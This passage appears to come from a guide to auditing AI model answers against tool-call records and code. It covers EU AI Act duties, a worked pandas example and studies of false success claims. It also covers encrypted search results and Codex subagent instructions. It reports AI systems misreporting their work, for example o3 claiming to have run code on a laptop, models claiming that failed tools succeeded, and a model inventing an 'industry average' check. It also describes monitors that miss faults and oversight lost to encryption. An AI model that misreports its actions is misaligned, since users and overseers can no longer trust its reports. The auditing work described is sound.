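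Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could therefore ask how the software contributed to the rejection, even if they never used it. The employer might consult the call record to answer, but Article 86 doesn't require it to hand over the record.

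Most of these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether the postponement covers it.

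## Checking an answer against its code and calls

An auditor who has the request, the reply and the input file can check an answer in five steps:

1. List the answer's factual claims and its claims of action, such as "I searched" or "I verified".
2. Match each claim to a call in the record.
3. Read the generated code for its inputs, filters, defaults and error handling.
4. Compare the printed output with the answer.
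5. Re-run the code on the same file.

Take a constructed example. A shop owner uploads a file of ten orders, `orders.csv`, and asks for the average order value. The amounts are 120, 80, 100, blank, 60, 140, 90, blank, 110 and 100. The call record contains one program:

```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
orders["amount"] = orders["amount"].fillna(0)
print(orders["amount"].mean())
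```

The program printed `80.0`. The assistant answered, "Your average order value is 80. I also checked the industry average, and your figure is close to it."

### Matching the claims to calls

The answer's two sentences contain three claims: the average is 80, the assistant checked an industry average, and the shop's figure is close to it. The first matches the program's output. The second would need a web search or another call that could have returned an industry figure, and the record contains no such call. The third could still be true, because the model may have a rough industry figure from its training data, but no tool output supports it.

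Before concluding that the model invented the check, the auditor has to confirm that the search didn't happen in an earlier turn of the conversation and that a setting such as Anthropic's `response_inclusion` didn't remove it from the reply.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* sorts claims by where they come from, and each kind needs different evidence. "Alice sent you 3 emails" repeats a tool's output, so the auditor looks for the number there. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, and the auditor can only use the record to confirm that the emails behind it exist. "No emails matched" is a claim of absence, which needs both an empty result and a sensible query, since a search for the wrong name, such as "Alicia", would also come back empty.

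For an answer to match a tool call, the call must have the right arguments as well as the right tool. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a small test of OpenAI's search tools in March 2026, found queries with outdated years, such as "latest developments in EU AI regulation 2023". The record of such a run shows a real search, but an answer about the latest rules would rest on results for the wrong year.

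The same problem occurred on a larger scale in Gurram's experiment with swapped arguments. In 157 of the 286 runs that went from a correct to an incorrect result, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. An answer can match a tool's output and still be wrong because the call used the wrong argument, such as the wrong city in a weather lookup.

Citations are a poor substitute for a record of the calls. In the March 2026 test, answers about the current price of bitcoin had no citations in two of three runs, yet the prices were accurate. Another answer mentioned "12 distinct sources" but cited only one. The test's write-up treats this as an overstatement, but the claim may well have been true, since a model can consult more pages than it cites, and a parallel test that read the API's own records found 12 sources for each successful search. The list of sources for that answer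 would have settled the question.

Finding the same number in an output isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues call a link between an output and a claim a "candidate link" when content could have passed from one to the other but nobody has established that the output supports the claim. One order in the shop's file is for 80, so software that only searches for "80" would find a match there, even though that order doesn't establish the average.

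### Reading the code

The code matters because a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. Four parts of it deserve attention.

**Inputs.** The auditor should check whether the program reads a file and, if so, which file and columns. Models sometimes type the data into the program instead. If the model had typed in the ten amounts and miscopied one, the average would have been wrong even though the calculation was correct.

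**Filters.** Some lines of code remove rows, for example by selecting a date range, deleting duplicates, or joining two tables and discarding unmatched rows. The row counts before and after each of these lines show how many rows it removed.

**Defaults.** In the shop's program, `fillna(0)` replaces both blanks with zero, so the program divides the eight known amounts' total of 800 by ten and returns 80. Without that line, the pandas library would have skipped the blanks and returned 100. Skipping blanks can also distort an average. If a program converts text to numbers with the option `errors="coerce"`, an amount written as "1,200" becomes a blank, and a later average leaves it out without warning.

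**Error handling.** A program can substitute a value when a step fails. If that value is zero, the call finishes normally and the logs contain no error message.

A detail as small as a precision setting can change the answer. In the 2024 forum thread *How to make Assistant API to output code that it generated*, a participant posted a record of the model adding up the first 100 decimals of pi and getting 477. The program sets the precision to 102 digits, enough for the 3, the 100 decimals and one spare digit. If the model had set it to 100, the program would have used only 99 decimals, with the last one rounded up, and returned 469 without any error.

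Comments in the code can help an auditor find the relevant line, but the model wrote them too, and they can be wrong. For example, the comment "remove incomplete orders" would be wrong above `fillna(0)`, which keeps those orders and replaces their missing values with zeros.

Whether the zeros are a mistake depends on what a blank means, and neither the code nor the file shows that. If the shop failed to record two amounts, 80 is too low, and the mean of the eight known amounts is 100. But if a blank marks a cancelled order that brought in no money, 80 is a reasonable average per order placed. The shop owner has to say which is true. The code also doesn't show why the model chose zero.

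### Comparing the output with the answer

The program printed 80.0 and the answer gives 80, so the model copied the result correctly. In other answers, the auditor might find that the model rounded a figure, changed the currency or presented a monthly total as an annual one. The auditor also checks whether the answer correctly describes what the number measures. For example, an average per order isn't the same as an average per customer, since one customer may have placed several orders.

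The auditor also has to check the record for anything the model left out of the answer. Two of the ten amounts were missing, but neither the answer nor the printed output shows this, so the auditor has to look at the file or the `fillna` line to notice it.

Models can also leave out information they received. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model, describes a test in which the model had a search tool whose results the user would not see. Anthropic inserted fake search results about Anthropic, and in some cases the model left their contents out of its answer. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, so an auditor who checked only the stated claims could miss the omission.

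### Re-running the code

Running the shop's program again on the same file should print 80.0. If it does, the auditor knows that this code and this file produce the number in the record. For the result to match, three things have to be the same:

- **The data.** The hash saved with the answer lets the auditor check this.
- **The library versions.** Pandas, for example, used to skip text columns when a program averaged a whole table. Since version 2.0, it stops with an error unless the program tells it to use only the numeric columns.
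- **The random seed.** This is a number that determines which "random" numbers a program draws. If the model's code didn't set one, a rerun will normally draw different numbers.

The software versions are the easiest of these to lose, because the software is installed on the provider's machine. A developer can have the program print the versions with its result.

A rerun can also go wrong for practical reasons. The file will probably have a different path on the auditor's computer. If a program depends on variables from an earlier program in the same session, the auditor has to run both in order. Generated code can delete or overwrite files, so it is safer to run it on a copy of the data in an isolated environment.

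A different new result is evidence against the record only after the auditor has ruled out the file, the versions, the seed and any use of the current date as causes.

A successful rerun doesn't show that the method was right. The shop's program will print 80.0 every time, with the same two zeros in the calculation. Deleting the `fillna` line and rerunning the program is a more useful test. The program then prints 100.0, so that line accounts for the whole difference.

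Re-running the model doesn't test whether the record of the first run is accurate. If the shop owner asks the same question again, the model may write a new program that skips the blanks and then answer 100, but the first program still printed 80. A second answer of 80 wouldn't confirm the record either, because the model might have reached the number in another way.

In Gurram's data, rerunning 10,396 recorded tool calls reproduced every output except the dates in weather forecasts. But two identical runs of the model GPT-4o-mini got different correct-or-incorrect labels on about 15% of tasks, even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output vary least. The tool calls were easier to reproduce because Gurram had built the tools to return the same output for the same input. Generated code does this only if the data, versions and seed are fixed.

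Re-running the model still helps a developer find out how common a fault is. If 15 of 20 new programs fill the blanks with zero, the product needs an instruction about missing values.

### The faults in the ten-order answer

| Part of the answer | Evidence | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The average is 80 | The program printed 80.0 after replacing two blanks with zero | Error in the method, if the blanks are unrecorded amounts. The model copied the output correctly |
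| No mention of the blanks | The file has two blanks, and the code fills them | Omission |
| "I also checked the industry average" | No search or other suitable call | Invented action |
| "your figure is close to it" | No industry figure in any output | Unsupported claim, though possibly true |

These faults need different remedies. Telling the model to leave missing amounts out of averages would correct the 80, and requiring every answer to give the number of missing values would fix the omission. Neither would stop the model from inventing a check, which may be the most harmful of the four faults because it gives the shop owner a reason to believe a figure that is probably wrong.

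### Claims of tool use that never happened

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, drew attention to invented tool use in April 2025 by investigating a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The researchers first found examples in conversations with the model. They then generated many more conversations automatically and analysed the transcripts with their own software, Docent.

In tests where o3 had no code tool, it often claimed to have run Python code. When a user asked for a random prime number, for example, it described running a program to find one. It also defended such claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and named the exact versions of macOS and Python. It claimed to have measured the running time on that computer, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the numbers into its answer.

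An auditor can reject that last claim without any record, because a model on OpenAI's servers has no laptop. But details such as an exact version number can make a false account more convincing. The researchers found the same behaviour in two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini.

The investigation is now historical, because the system is no longer in production. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the released o3 could run Python and browse the web. Providers have since begun testing for this kind of claim. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether the model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing inputs.

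### Measurements in newer models

The most recent figures come from *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026). Zhu, Xie and colleagues gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. They counted cases of "false success", in which a model claimed without evidence that an unavailable action or task had succeeded. They tried three sets of instructions: an ordinary request for a helpful and accurate answer, the same request with an added instruction to be open about failures, and a fixed format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

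The table shows the share of answers with false success for the three models in the original study. The researchers later added three smaller models and found similar results.

| Model | Ordinary request | Openness instruction | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The tasks were in five groups of equal size, and the errors were concentrated in two of them, so the first column doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 5 misreports a third of all tool failures. In one of the two, the user forced a choice between answers, and the three models' false-success rate with the ordinary request was 85%. In the other, the user wanted the failure concealed. In the other three groups, where the user asked neutrally, said the matter was urgent or mentioned an expected answer, the rate was close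 to zero. The groups contained different tasks, though, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

The user's question is also evidence for an auditor, because it can limit what the assistant reports. A user who asks "Did the tests pass? Just yes or no" leaves the assistant little room to say that the test program crashed, so a plain "yes" is worth checking against the test output.

The fixed format also raised the share of answers that the annotators judged useful, from 74.9% with the ordinary request to 98.8% across all six models. But every task involved a failed tool, so the study doesn't show whether the format would make models hold back valid results when a tool works. Also, no second person labeled the answers independently.

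These results seem to contradict *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, in which agents reported declared failures honestly. The questions probably explain the difference. That study used plain requests for a value, such as an account balance. Zhu and colleagues also found almost no errors on similarly neutral requests.

When the tool didn't declare the failure, the share of dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the study's main prompt, depended on what the model received instead of a usable value:

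| What the tool returned, marked "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A redacted value | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model did worst when something filled the place of the answer, even just the word "[REDACTED]". The study also counts treating missing data as zero as a form of fabrication. The shop's program makes a similar mistake in its code. A check for invented numbers wouldn't find it, because the program did print 80.

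Adding one line to the prompt, which required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Nearly all answers marked `FAILED` were honest, while almost half of those without a status line contained a fabrication. A developer can search for the status line automatically, but it is still text that the model writes. Some answers in the study had a correct `FAILED` above a false explanation, so the status line is best used to choose which answers to check against the record.

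Gurram tested an older objection to such studies, that simulated tools might encourage models to make things up. Four OpenAI models did 80 tasks each with simulated and with real tools. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of those with real tools, a difference that could be due to chance.

The software around a model seems to matter more. One version of the open model Qwen2.5 made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's test software and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in format for tool calls. A developer therefore has to measure a product's tool-call rate in the product itself.

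The providers' own reports on newer models are harder to turn into rates:

- Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has a much lower tendency than any earlier Claude model to fail to report flawed code. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists failures from the same report. The model claimed to be watching over code changes when it wasn't, and it fabricated a check of which model had produced a transcript.
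- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a test that takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the last reply. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, many of OpenAI's observations of misbehaviour came from such simulations. They included cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to users.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they may say little about invented tool results.

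User reports suggest other places to look. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects complaints that the model in Anthropic's programming tool reported output no tool had produced. One involves batches of calls that were partly cancelled or seemed to return nothing. That would fit the finding about failures without an error message, but complaints can't show how often this happens.

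### Matching claims to tool receipts automatically

Checking every answer by hand takes too long for a product with many users. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes NabaOS, a system that automates the checking. NabaOS runs the tools itself and issues a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as names or prices, and the time. NabaOS signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

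The model then writes its answer and labels each claim with its type and the receipt it relies on. The system looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the count and the facts. If the model claims five emails and the receipt records three, the system flags the claim. Claude added the labels in about 92% of cases and open models in about 85%. The system treats an answer without labels as having no evidence.

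Abhinaba Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 answers with an inserted fault and 600 without one. Basu's paper reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds.

| Inserted fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
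| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

The 91% is doubtful. Each type of fault appeared 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of these six figures, about 87%. The faults were also artificial, and real ones may be subtler.

Even a 4% false-alarm rate can be a burden if faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a fault. At the reported rates, the system would catch about nine of these and flag about 40 clean answers, so roughly four in five flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged answers, but less so if the product blocks them.

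In the published format, the signature covers the tool's name, the two hashes, the time and the receipt's identifier. It doesn't cover the number of results or the extracted facts, although the paper claims that changing the number would invalidate it. An auditor who has the original output can still check the number by recounting the results, because the signature covers the output's hash.

Simpler checks can do worse than chance. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. The monitor withheld 186 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong when checked against the true values. Withholding the same number of answers at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong ones. Some of the shortfall came from variation between the two runs,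 but the number check also mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported figures.

A number can also be correct without appearing in any output, for example when the model converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Gurram's separate scoring method, which requires the true values, allows for unit conversions and simple averages. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for AI agents that design changes to genomes, is stricter. It counts a quantity as fabricated if the model states it as fact and no tool call produced it. This rule suits a field where validated tools should do every calculation, but in an ordinary assistant it would also flag arithmetic the model did correctly without a tool.

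NabaOS can issue receipts only for tools that its own software runs. A developer could therefore use it for client-side tools, but only the provider could issue receipts for hosted tools. The developer can still check claims against the provider's call record, but without a signature of their own to protect that record. When NabaOS has no access to an agent's calls, it reopens the cited web addresses, repeats calculations, checks that dates are consistent and consults other sources.

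In the ten-order example, receipts would expose the invented check, because there is no receipt for a search. The average of 80 would pass, because the program did return 80 and the system only compares claims with what the tools returned. It doesn't check whether the program should have filled the blanks with zero.

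## Search results and subagent instructions that developers cannot read

An auditor can compare a claim with a tool's output only if the output is readable. Developers receive some parts of the call record in encrypted form. They can store these parts and send them back, but only the provider can decrypt them. Anthropic encrypts the text of web search results. OpenAI encrypts many of the instructions that its models write for subagents, which are additional model runs that take over part of a task.

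### Anthropic's encrypted search results

Each search result from Anthropic contains the page's title and address, the date of the site's last update (`page_age`), and encrypted text that developers can't read (`encrypted_content`). To continue the conversation, developers have to store the encrypted text and send it back unchanged, so that Anthropic's API can decrypt it and restore the results to the model's context. If the text is missing or altered, the request fails.

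Developers can read page text only in the citations, each of which quotes at most 150 characters. In Anthropic's example, the model answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The quoted passage gives his dates of birth and death, then breaks off in a list of his professions without mentioning Petoskey. The birthplace may be further down the page, but developers can't tell from the record whether the model read it there or supplied it from its training data.

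A short quotation can also leave out a condition. If one sentence on a shop's page allows returns within 30 days and the next excludes sale items, the citation might contain only the first.

An auditor can tell whether a search found anything even when the results are encrypted. A search without matches returns an empty list, and a failed search returns an error code, so the auditor can check an answer such as "I found no recent articles".

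### Dynamic filtering

In a basic search, all the results enter the model's context. With dynamic filtering, available since the tool version `web_search_20260209`, generated code first selects what the model will read. Anthropic's stated purpose is to use fewer tokens, the units of text by which it charges. One of its examples asks for the current share prices of Apple and Google and for the better price-earnings ratio. Such a request could run as follows:

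1. The model writes a program that searches for both companies.
2. Anthropic runs the program, and the search results go to the program instead of the model.
3. The program picks out the lines that seem to contain prices and earnings, and prints them.
4. The printed lines enter the model's context, and the model writes its answer from them.

A faulty filter can therefore cause a wrong answer even when the right figure is on the page. If the program keeps only the first dollar amount it finds, it might pass yesterday's closing price to the model and discard today's.

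Each search that a program runs, and each result it receives, carries a `caller` value that identifies the code execution call that triggered the search. An auditor can use these values to sort searches by program, for example when an answer involved three programs and eight searches.

The auditor can then read the program's selection rule but can't test it on the original results, because their text is encrypted. The shop's program in the previous section was easy to rerun because the auditor had the same file. According to Anthropic's guide, the reply also contains the result of the code execution, but the guide has no example for a filtered search. A developer who plans to rely on the program's printed output should first send a test request to check that the output is readable.

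The `response_inclusion` setting, added in version `web_search_20260318`, can remove even the queries and addresses of these searches. It doesn't affect searches that the model calls directly, or searches from a program that paused before finishing, because the developer has to send those results back in the next request.

The reply's `usage` block gives the number of web searches. If the count is three but the record contains no searches, the setting probably removed them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the count includes removed searches, but it probably does, because Anthropic charges for each successful search.

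If the developer sets `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`, the page text is still encrypted, but the search results go to the model without passing through a program first.

### Fetching the cited page again

Without the text, an auditor can open the cited address and look for the quoted passage.

| What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The passage is there and the page supports the claim | The claim has support, and the model probably read the same text |
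| The passage is there, but the rest of the page contradicts the claim | The answer probably left something out, unless the rest has changed |
| The passage is gone | The page has changed or the site shows visitors different versions. The model didn't necessarily invent the claim |

For the Shannon answer, this works well. The auditor can search the Wikipedia article for "Petoskey" and, because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions, can also open the one that was online at the time of the answer. Few other sites offer earlier versions. Public web archives have copies of many pages, but seldom from the right hour, which makes them nearly useless for a share price. The recorded `page_age` can show that a page has changed, if the site now gives a later date. An unchanged date is weaker evidence that the page is the same, since sites can edit a page without updating its date.

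Personalised pages are a harder problem, because the auditor may receive a different version even when fetching the page at the same moment as the assistant. A shop can set prices by country, and a news site can show subscribers more text than other visitors. Developers can also use the `user_location` setting in Anthropic's tool to adapt search results to a city, region, country or time zone. Logging this setting helps explain why one user's results differed from another's, but it doesn't let the auditor recover the page.

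OpenAI's `web_search_call.results` value might make all this unnecessary for its models, but it is unclear whether it includes page text. A developer can test this by asking about a long, stable page and checking whether the returned results contain a sentence from the middle of it. If they contain only a title and a short extract, the developer has little more than the 150 characters Anthropic provides.

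The most practical precaution is to have the product fetch and save each cited page as soon as the answer arrives. The saved copy may still differ from what the model read, but saving it immediately gives the page less time to change. When the exact text matters, the developer can use a client-side search tool instead and log the text it passes to the model.

### How Codex came to encrypt instructions

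Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. Its open-source client runs commands and saves a log of each session on the developer's computer, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. For a large task, the main agent can create several subagents, such as one to change an interface and another to write tests.

Until June 2026, the log contained the instruction that each subagent received. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives the example "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." In the newer logs, an unreadable string stands in its place. The article explains how this works:

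1. The main agent generates the instruction on OpenAI's servers.
2. OpenAI's Responses API encrypts the instruction and sends the result to the client.
3. The client saves the encrypted text and, when it starts the subagent, returns it to the API unchanged.
4. The API decrypts it and gives the subagent the readable version.

The encryption covers the instruction that creates a subagent (`spawn_agent`), later messages to it (`send_message`) and further tasks (`followup_task`). The client cannot decrypt this text, so changing its display settings wouldn't make it readable.

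*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the change to pull request 26210, a proposed code change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". OpenAI merged it on June 5 and released it three days later in version 0.138.0 of the Codex command-line program. The change applied to MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two systems for running subagents. The older MultiAgentV1 kept its readable instructions.

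On June 13, Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened GitHub issue 28058 to report that developers could no longer read subagent instructions and to propose a fix. Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) dates two further changes to July 14. Pull request 33030 removed the task text from the list of running agents, and version 0.144.4 made MultiAgentV2 mandatory for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. According to Vaughan, issue 28058 was still open on July 27, and OpenAI had not officially answered it.

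| Model | Subagent instructions in the local log, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Readable |
| GPT-5.5 | Encrypted for a time, probably readable again |

Sources conflict on whether GPT-5.5 must encrypt its instructions to subagents. Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* lists it among the models with compulsory encryption and cites issue 31097, in which users complained that they couldn't switch MultiAgentV2 off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI had apparently moved GPT-5.5 back to the readable system by mid-July. The Decoder's version is more likely because it explains the earlier complaints, and because a July 24 post by Vaughan (2026) names only Sol and Terra as models that ignore the switch.

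It isn't clear whether OpenAI has changed Codex since July. The Responses API, which encrypts the messages between agents, was still doing so in November 2026.

### What developers lost

Developers can still see when Codex created a subagent, which commands it ran, which files it changed and what it returned. Suppose a subagent deletes a login test it was meant to repair. The log contains the command that deleted the file, but developers can no longer tell whether the main agent asked for outdated tests to be removed or asked for a repair that the subagent carried out badly. They might need to give the main agent clearer instructions in the first case, and limit what subagents may delete in the second.

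*Codex Is Still Open Source* points out that the loss also affects control during a run. Previously, a person or monitoring program could read an instruction and object before the subagent acted on it. Now they have to wait for the first suspicious command.

*L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports further objections. The developer who opened the GitHub issue compared the situation to building Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and then being unable to audit it. Another developer called the lack of transparency catastrophic. Some had stopped using subagents or moved to other open-source tools.

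Vaughan calls the change a compliance liability for firms that must keep audit trails. How serious it is depends on a firm's rules. The EU AI Act's article on record-keeping, for example, doesn't mention instructions between agents. But if a firm's own policy requires a record of every instruction given to an automated system, the firm could no longer produce that record from Codex's local log. Vaughan adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its compliance service for large customers keeps a readable copy.

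Users also reported technical faults in the new system. The Decoder describes reports that subagents failed to start because the system couldn't decrypt their instructions, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. In issue 27331, which Vaughan summarises, users with certain account types received an error on every turn after switching on MultiAgentV2. The GPT-5.5 users in issue 31097 found that some documented controls for custom agents had stopped working. These reports don't show how common the failures were.

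### The proposed fix and the workarounds

Remizov proposed adding a separate readable field for the log while still encrypting the message that OpenAI sends to the subagent. According to Vaughan, a modified version of Codex already does this.

The readable field would be good evidence only if it contained the same text as the encrypted message. OpenAI could guarantee this by copying the text before encrypting it, but a modified client can't, because it receives the message already encrypted. The client presumably has the model write the instruction a second time, in a field that the API doesn't encrypt, and the two versions could differ.

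Vaughan lists several workarounds that don't depend on OpenAI:

- **Use GPT-5.6 Luna**, which keeps the instructions readable. It is the smallest of the three models, so it may do worse on difficult tasks.
- **Run each subtask as a separate Codex session.** The developer's own script takes the result of one session and passes it to the next as an ordinary prompt. The instruction is then in a file on the developer's computer.
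- **Override the list of model settings** with a custom file that assigns the older system to a model. This came from a user in issue 31097, and a later version of Codex may block it.
- **Log the subagents' results** and compare them with the developer's original request. This often provides enough context, but the instruction itself has to be guessed.

Vaughan also suggests copying the instruction before encryption with a hook, a small script that Codex runs before each tool call. He warns that the hook might receive only encrypted text. The hook runs on the developer's computer, so this is almost certain if the API encrypts the instruction on OpenAI's servers, as *Codex Is Still Open Source* describes.

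Separate sessions give the most reliable record but require extra programming. An easier option is to tell each subagent to begin its answer by repeating its task. However, the model writes that repetition as new text, so a developer could mistake an error in it for an error in the original instruction.

### Subagents in OpenAI's APIs

Developers who build their own products can use subagents through the Responses API, where OpenAI runs the whole arrangement on its servers. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the July 2026 guide to this feature, uses the example of a code review with three agents, for correctness, security and missing tests. The record of the call that creates the security agent might look like this, with invented values:

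```json
{
  "type": "multi_agent_call",
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "action": "spawn_agent",
  "arguments": "{\"task_name\": \"security\", \"fork_turns\": \"all\", \"message\": \"enc_...\"}",
  "agent": {"agent_name": "/root"}
}
```

The developer can see that the main agent (`/root`) created a subagent named `security`. The `fork_turns` value controls how much of the conversation the subagent receives, and "all" suggests that it received everything up to that point. The instruction in `message` is encrypted. Every `agent_message` item, which carries text from one agent to another, also has encrypted content, but its sender and recipient are readable.

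The subagents' own work is easier to follow. Each item is labeled with an agent's name, and OpenAI's sample program prints the text that each subagent writes. So a developer can apparently read the security agent's findings, even though the message that delivers them to the main agent is encrypted. Subagents can also call functions in the developer's program, so the developer has an independent log of those calls.

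The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide, whose examples use a newer model, describes the same encrypted items. According to both editions, reasoning summaries aren't available in this mode, so developers can't use them for hints about why the main agent divided the work as it did.

OpenAI doesn't mention encryption in its guide to the Agents API, which runs longer sessions, but warns that coordination items can omit the content of messages. These items record one agent creating, messaging, waiting for or interrupting another. An `agent_message` item contains the text "when available". The event stream therefore isn't a full transcript, and OpenAI directs developers instead to the saved items and turns, which include each subagent's history.

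OpenAI's example gives two subagents one set of release notes each. One set announces that an export function now returns a download address instead of the file, and that client programs need to be updated. If the final summary doesn't mention the need for an update, an auditor would first look for the findings in the saved history of the subagent that was given those notes. If the findings mention it, the main agent left it out when combining the results. If they don't, the auditor needs to know what the subagent received, but OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether the saved history always includes the main agent's instruction. A developer can check by running the example and reading the history before relying on it.

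In the Agents API, a completed "create" action means only that the subagent exists, not that it finished its task. All the agents in a session also share one set of files, so an auditor can't tell from a changed file which agent changed it. To find out, the developer can retrieve the turn in which a command ran and read the turn's `subagent_id`, which is null for the main agent.

Subagents in the Agents API can't call functions in the developer's program, so the developer has no log of such calls to compare with OpenAI's record. If the developer supplies the machine the agents work on, or runs an MCP server they use, that machine or server can still provide an independent log.

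| | Codex with Sol or Terra, July 2026 | Responses API | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the subagent | Encrypted | Encrypted | Can be missing from the stream, possibly in the saved history |
| Subagent's tool calls | In the local log | In the reply, with the agent's name | In the saved items, traceable through the turn |
| Independent log | The developer's own computer | The developer's functions | The developer's machine or MCP server, if used |

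### The reasons for withholding

Anthropic's search guide gives no reason for encrypting page text, and OpenAI had not explained the encryption in Codex when The Decoder reported on it in July.

| Possible reason | Who gives it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against copying | Outsiders, for Codex | Honest developers also lose the instructions |
| Privacy | Outsiders, for Codex's subagent messages | The developer could keep a readable copy |
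| Protection of messages against alteration | Outsiders, for Codex | A signature could do this without hiding the text |
| Volume | Anthropic, for filtering results and for the option to drop them. xAI, for leaving out outputs by default | Encryption doesn't make text shorter |
| Prevention of misuse | Neither Anthropic's search guide nor OpenAI's subagent guides | Hard to assess without a stated threat |

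The most common guess is that OpenAI encrypts Codex's instructions to subagents to prevent copying. A competitor can train its own model on the output of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Instructions to subagents would be useful training material because they show how a strong model divides a difficult task. This would also explain why OpenAI left the subagents' commands and results readable, if it considers them less valuable than the division of work. But competitors can still train on the readable parts, so encryption gives only partial protection.

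**Privacy** is an equally plausible and simpler explanation, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate data, including the model's reasoning, so that the developer's software can hold it between requests and OpenAI doesn't have to store it in readable form. According to PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, a Polish report on OpenAI's technical description of Codex, the company chose not to store data from earlier requests because storing it would conflict with its privacy promises to business customers. That description predates the encryption of subagent instructions, so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's motive for the later change. Privacy also explains why OpenAI wouldn't want to keep the text, but not why the developer, whose project the instructions concern, should have no readable copy.

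Because the client stores the message and then sends it back, someone might be able to alter the instruction and make a subagent do something the main agent never requested. A digital signature would let OpenAI detect such a change while leaving the text readable, so the risk of alteration doesn't justify hiding the instruction.

**Volume** is the best-documented reason developers can't read search results, but it only explains why results are left out. Anthropic offers a setting that omits them, intended for workflows that don't need the raw search content. Volume can't explain encrypted page text, which still takes up space in the reply.

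Misuse might be a concern for web search if readable results would let people copy large numbers of pages cheaply through Anthropic's API. Copyright or contracts with search companies could also be reasons for the encryption, but all of these explanations are speculative.

The main argument against encrypting subagent instructions is that they differ from the model's reasoning. *Codex Is Still Open Source* accepts that Codex had long hidden its reasoning, but argues that an instruction causes another agent to act, and that agent can delete files or run commands. People who suspect the encryption is meant to prevent distillation think OpenAI regards the instructions as similar to reasoning, since a model generates both while working toward an answer. The article's distinction is more useful for an audit, because a developer can judge a finished program without the reasoning behind it but needs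 the instruction to judge whether a subagent did what it was told.

OpenAI itself says in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that security teams need records explaining agents' behaviour in order to govern those agents. The readable field that Remizov proposed would give other companies' security teams such a record, but it would also give competitors the text that OpenAI may be trying to protect. OpenAI could limit the field to customers who need it for audits, but individual developers would then still have only the encrypted version.

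## Testing whether the provider's record is complete and true

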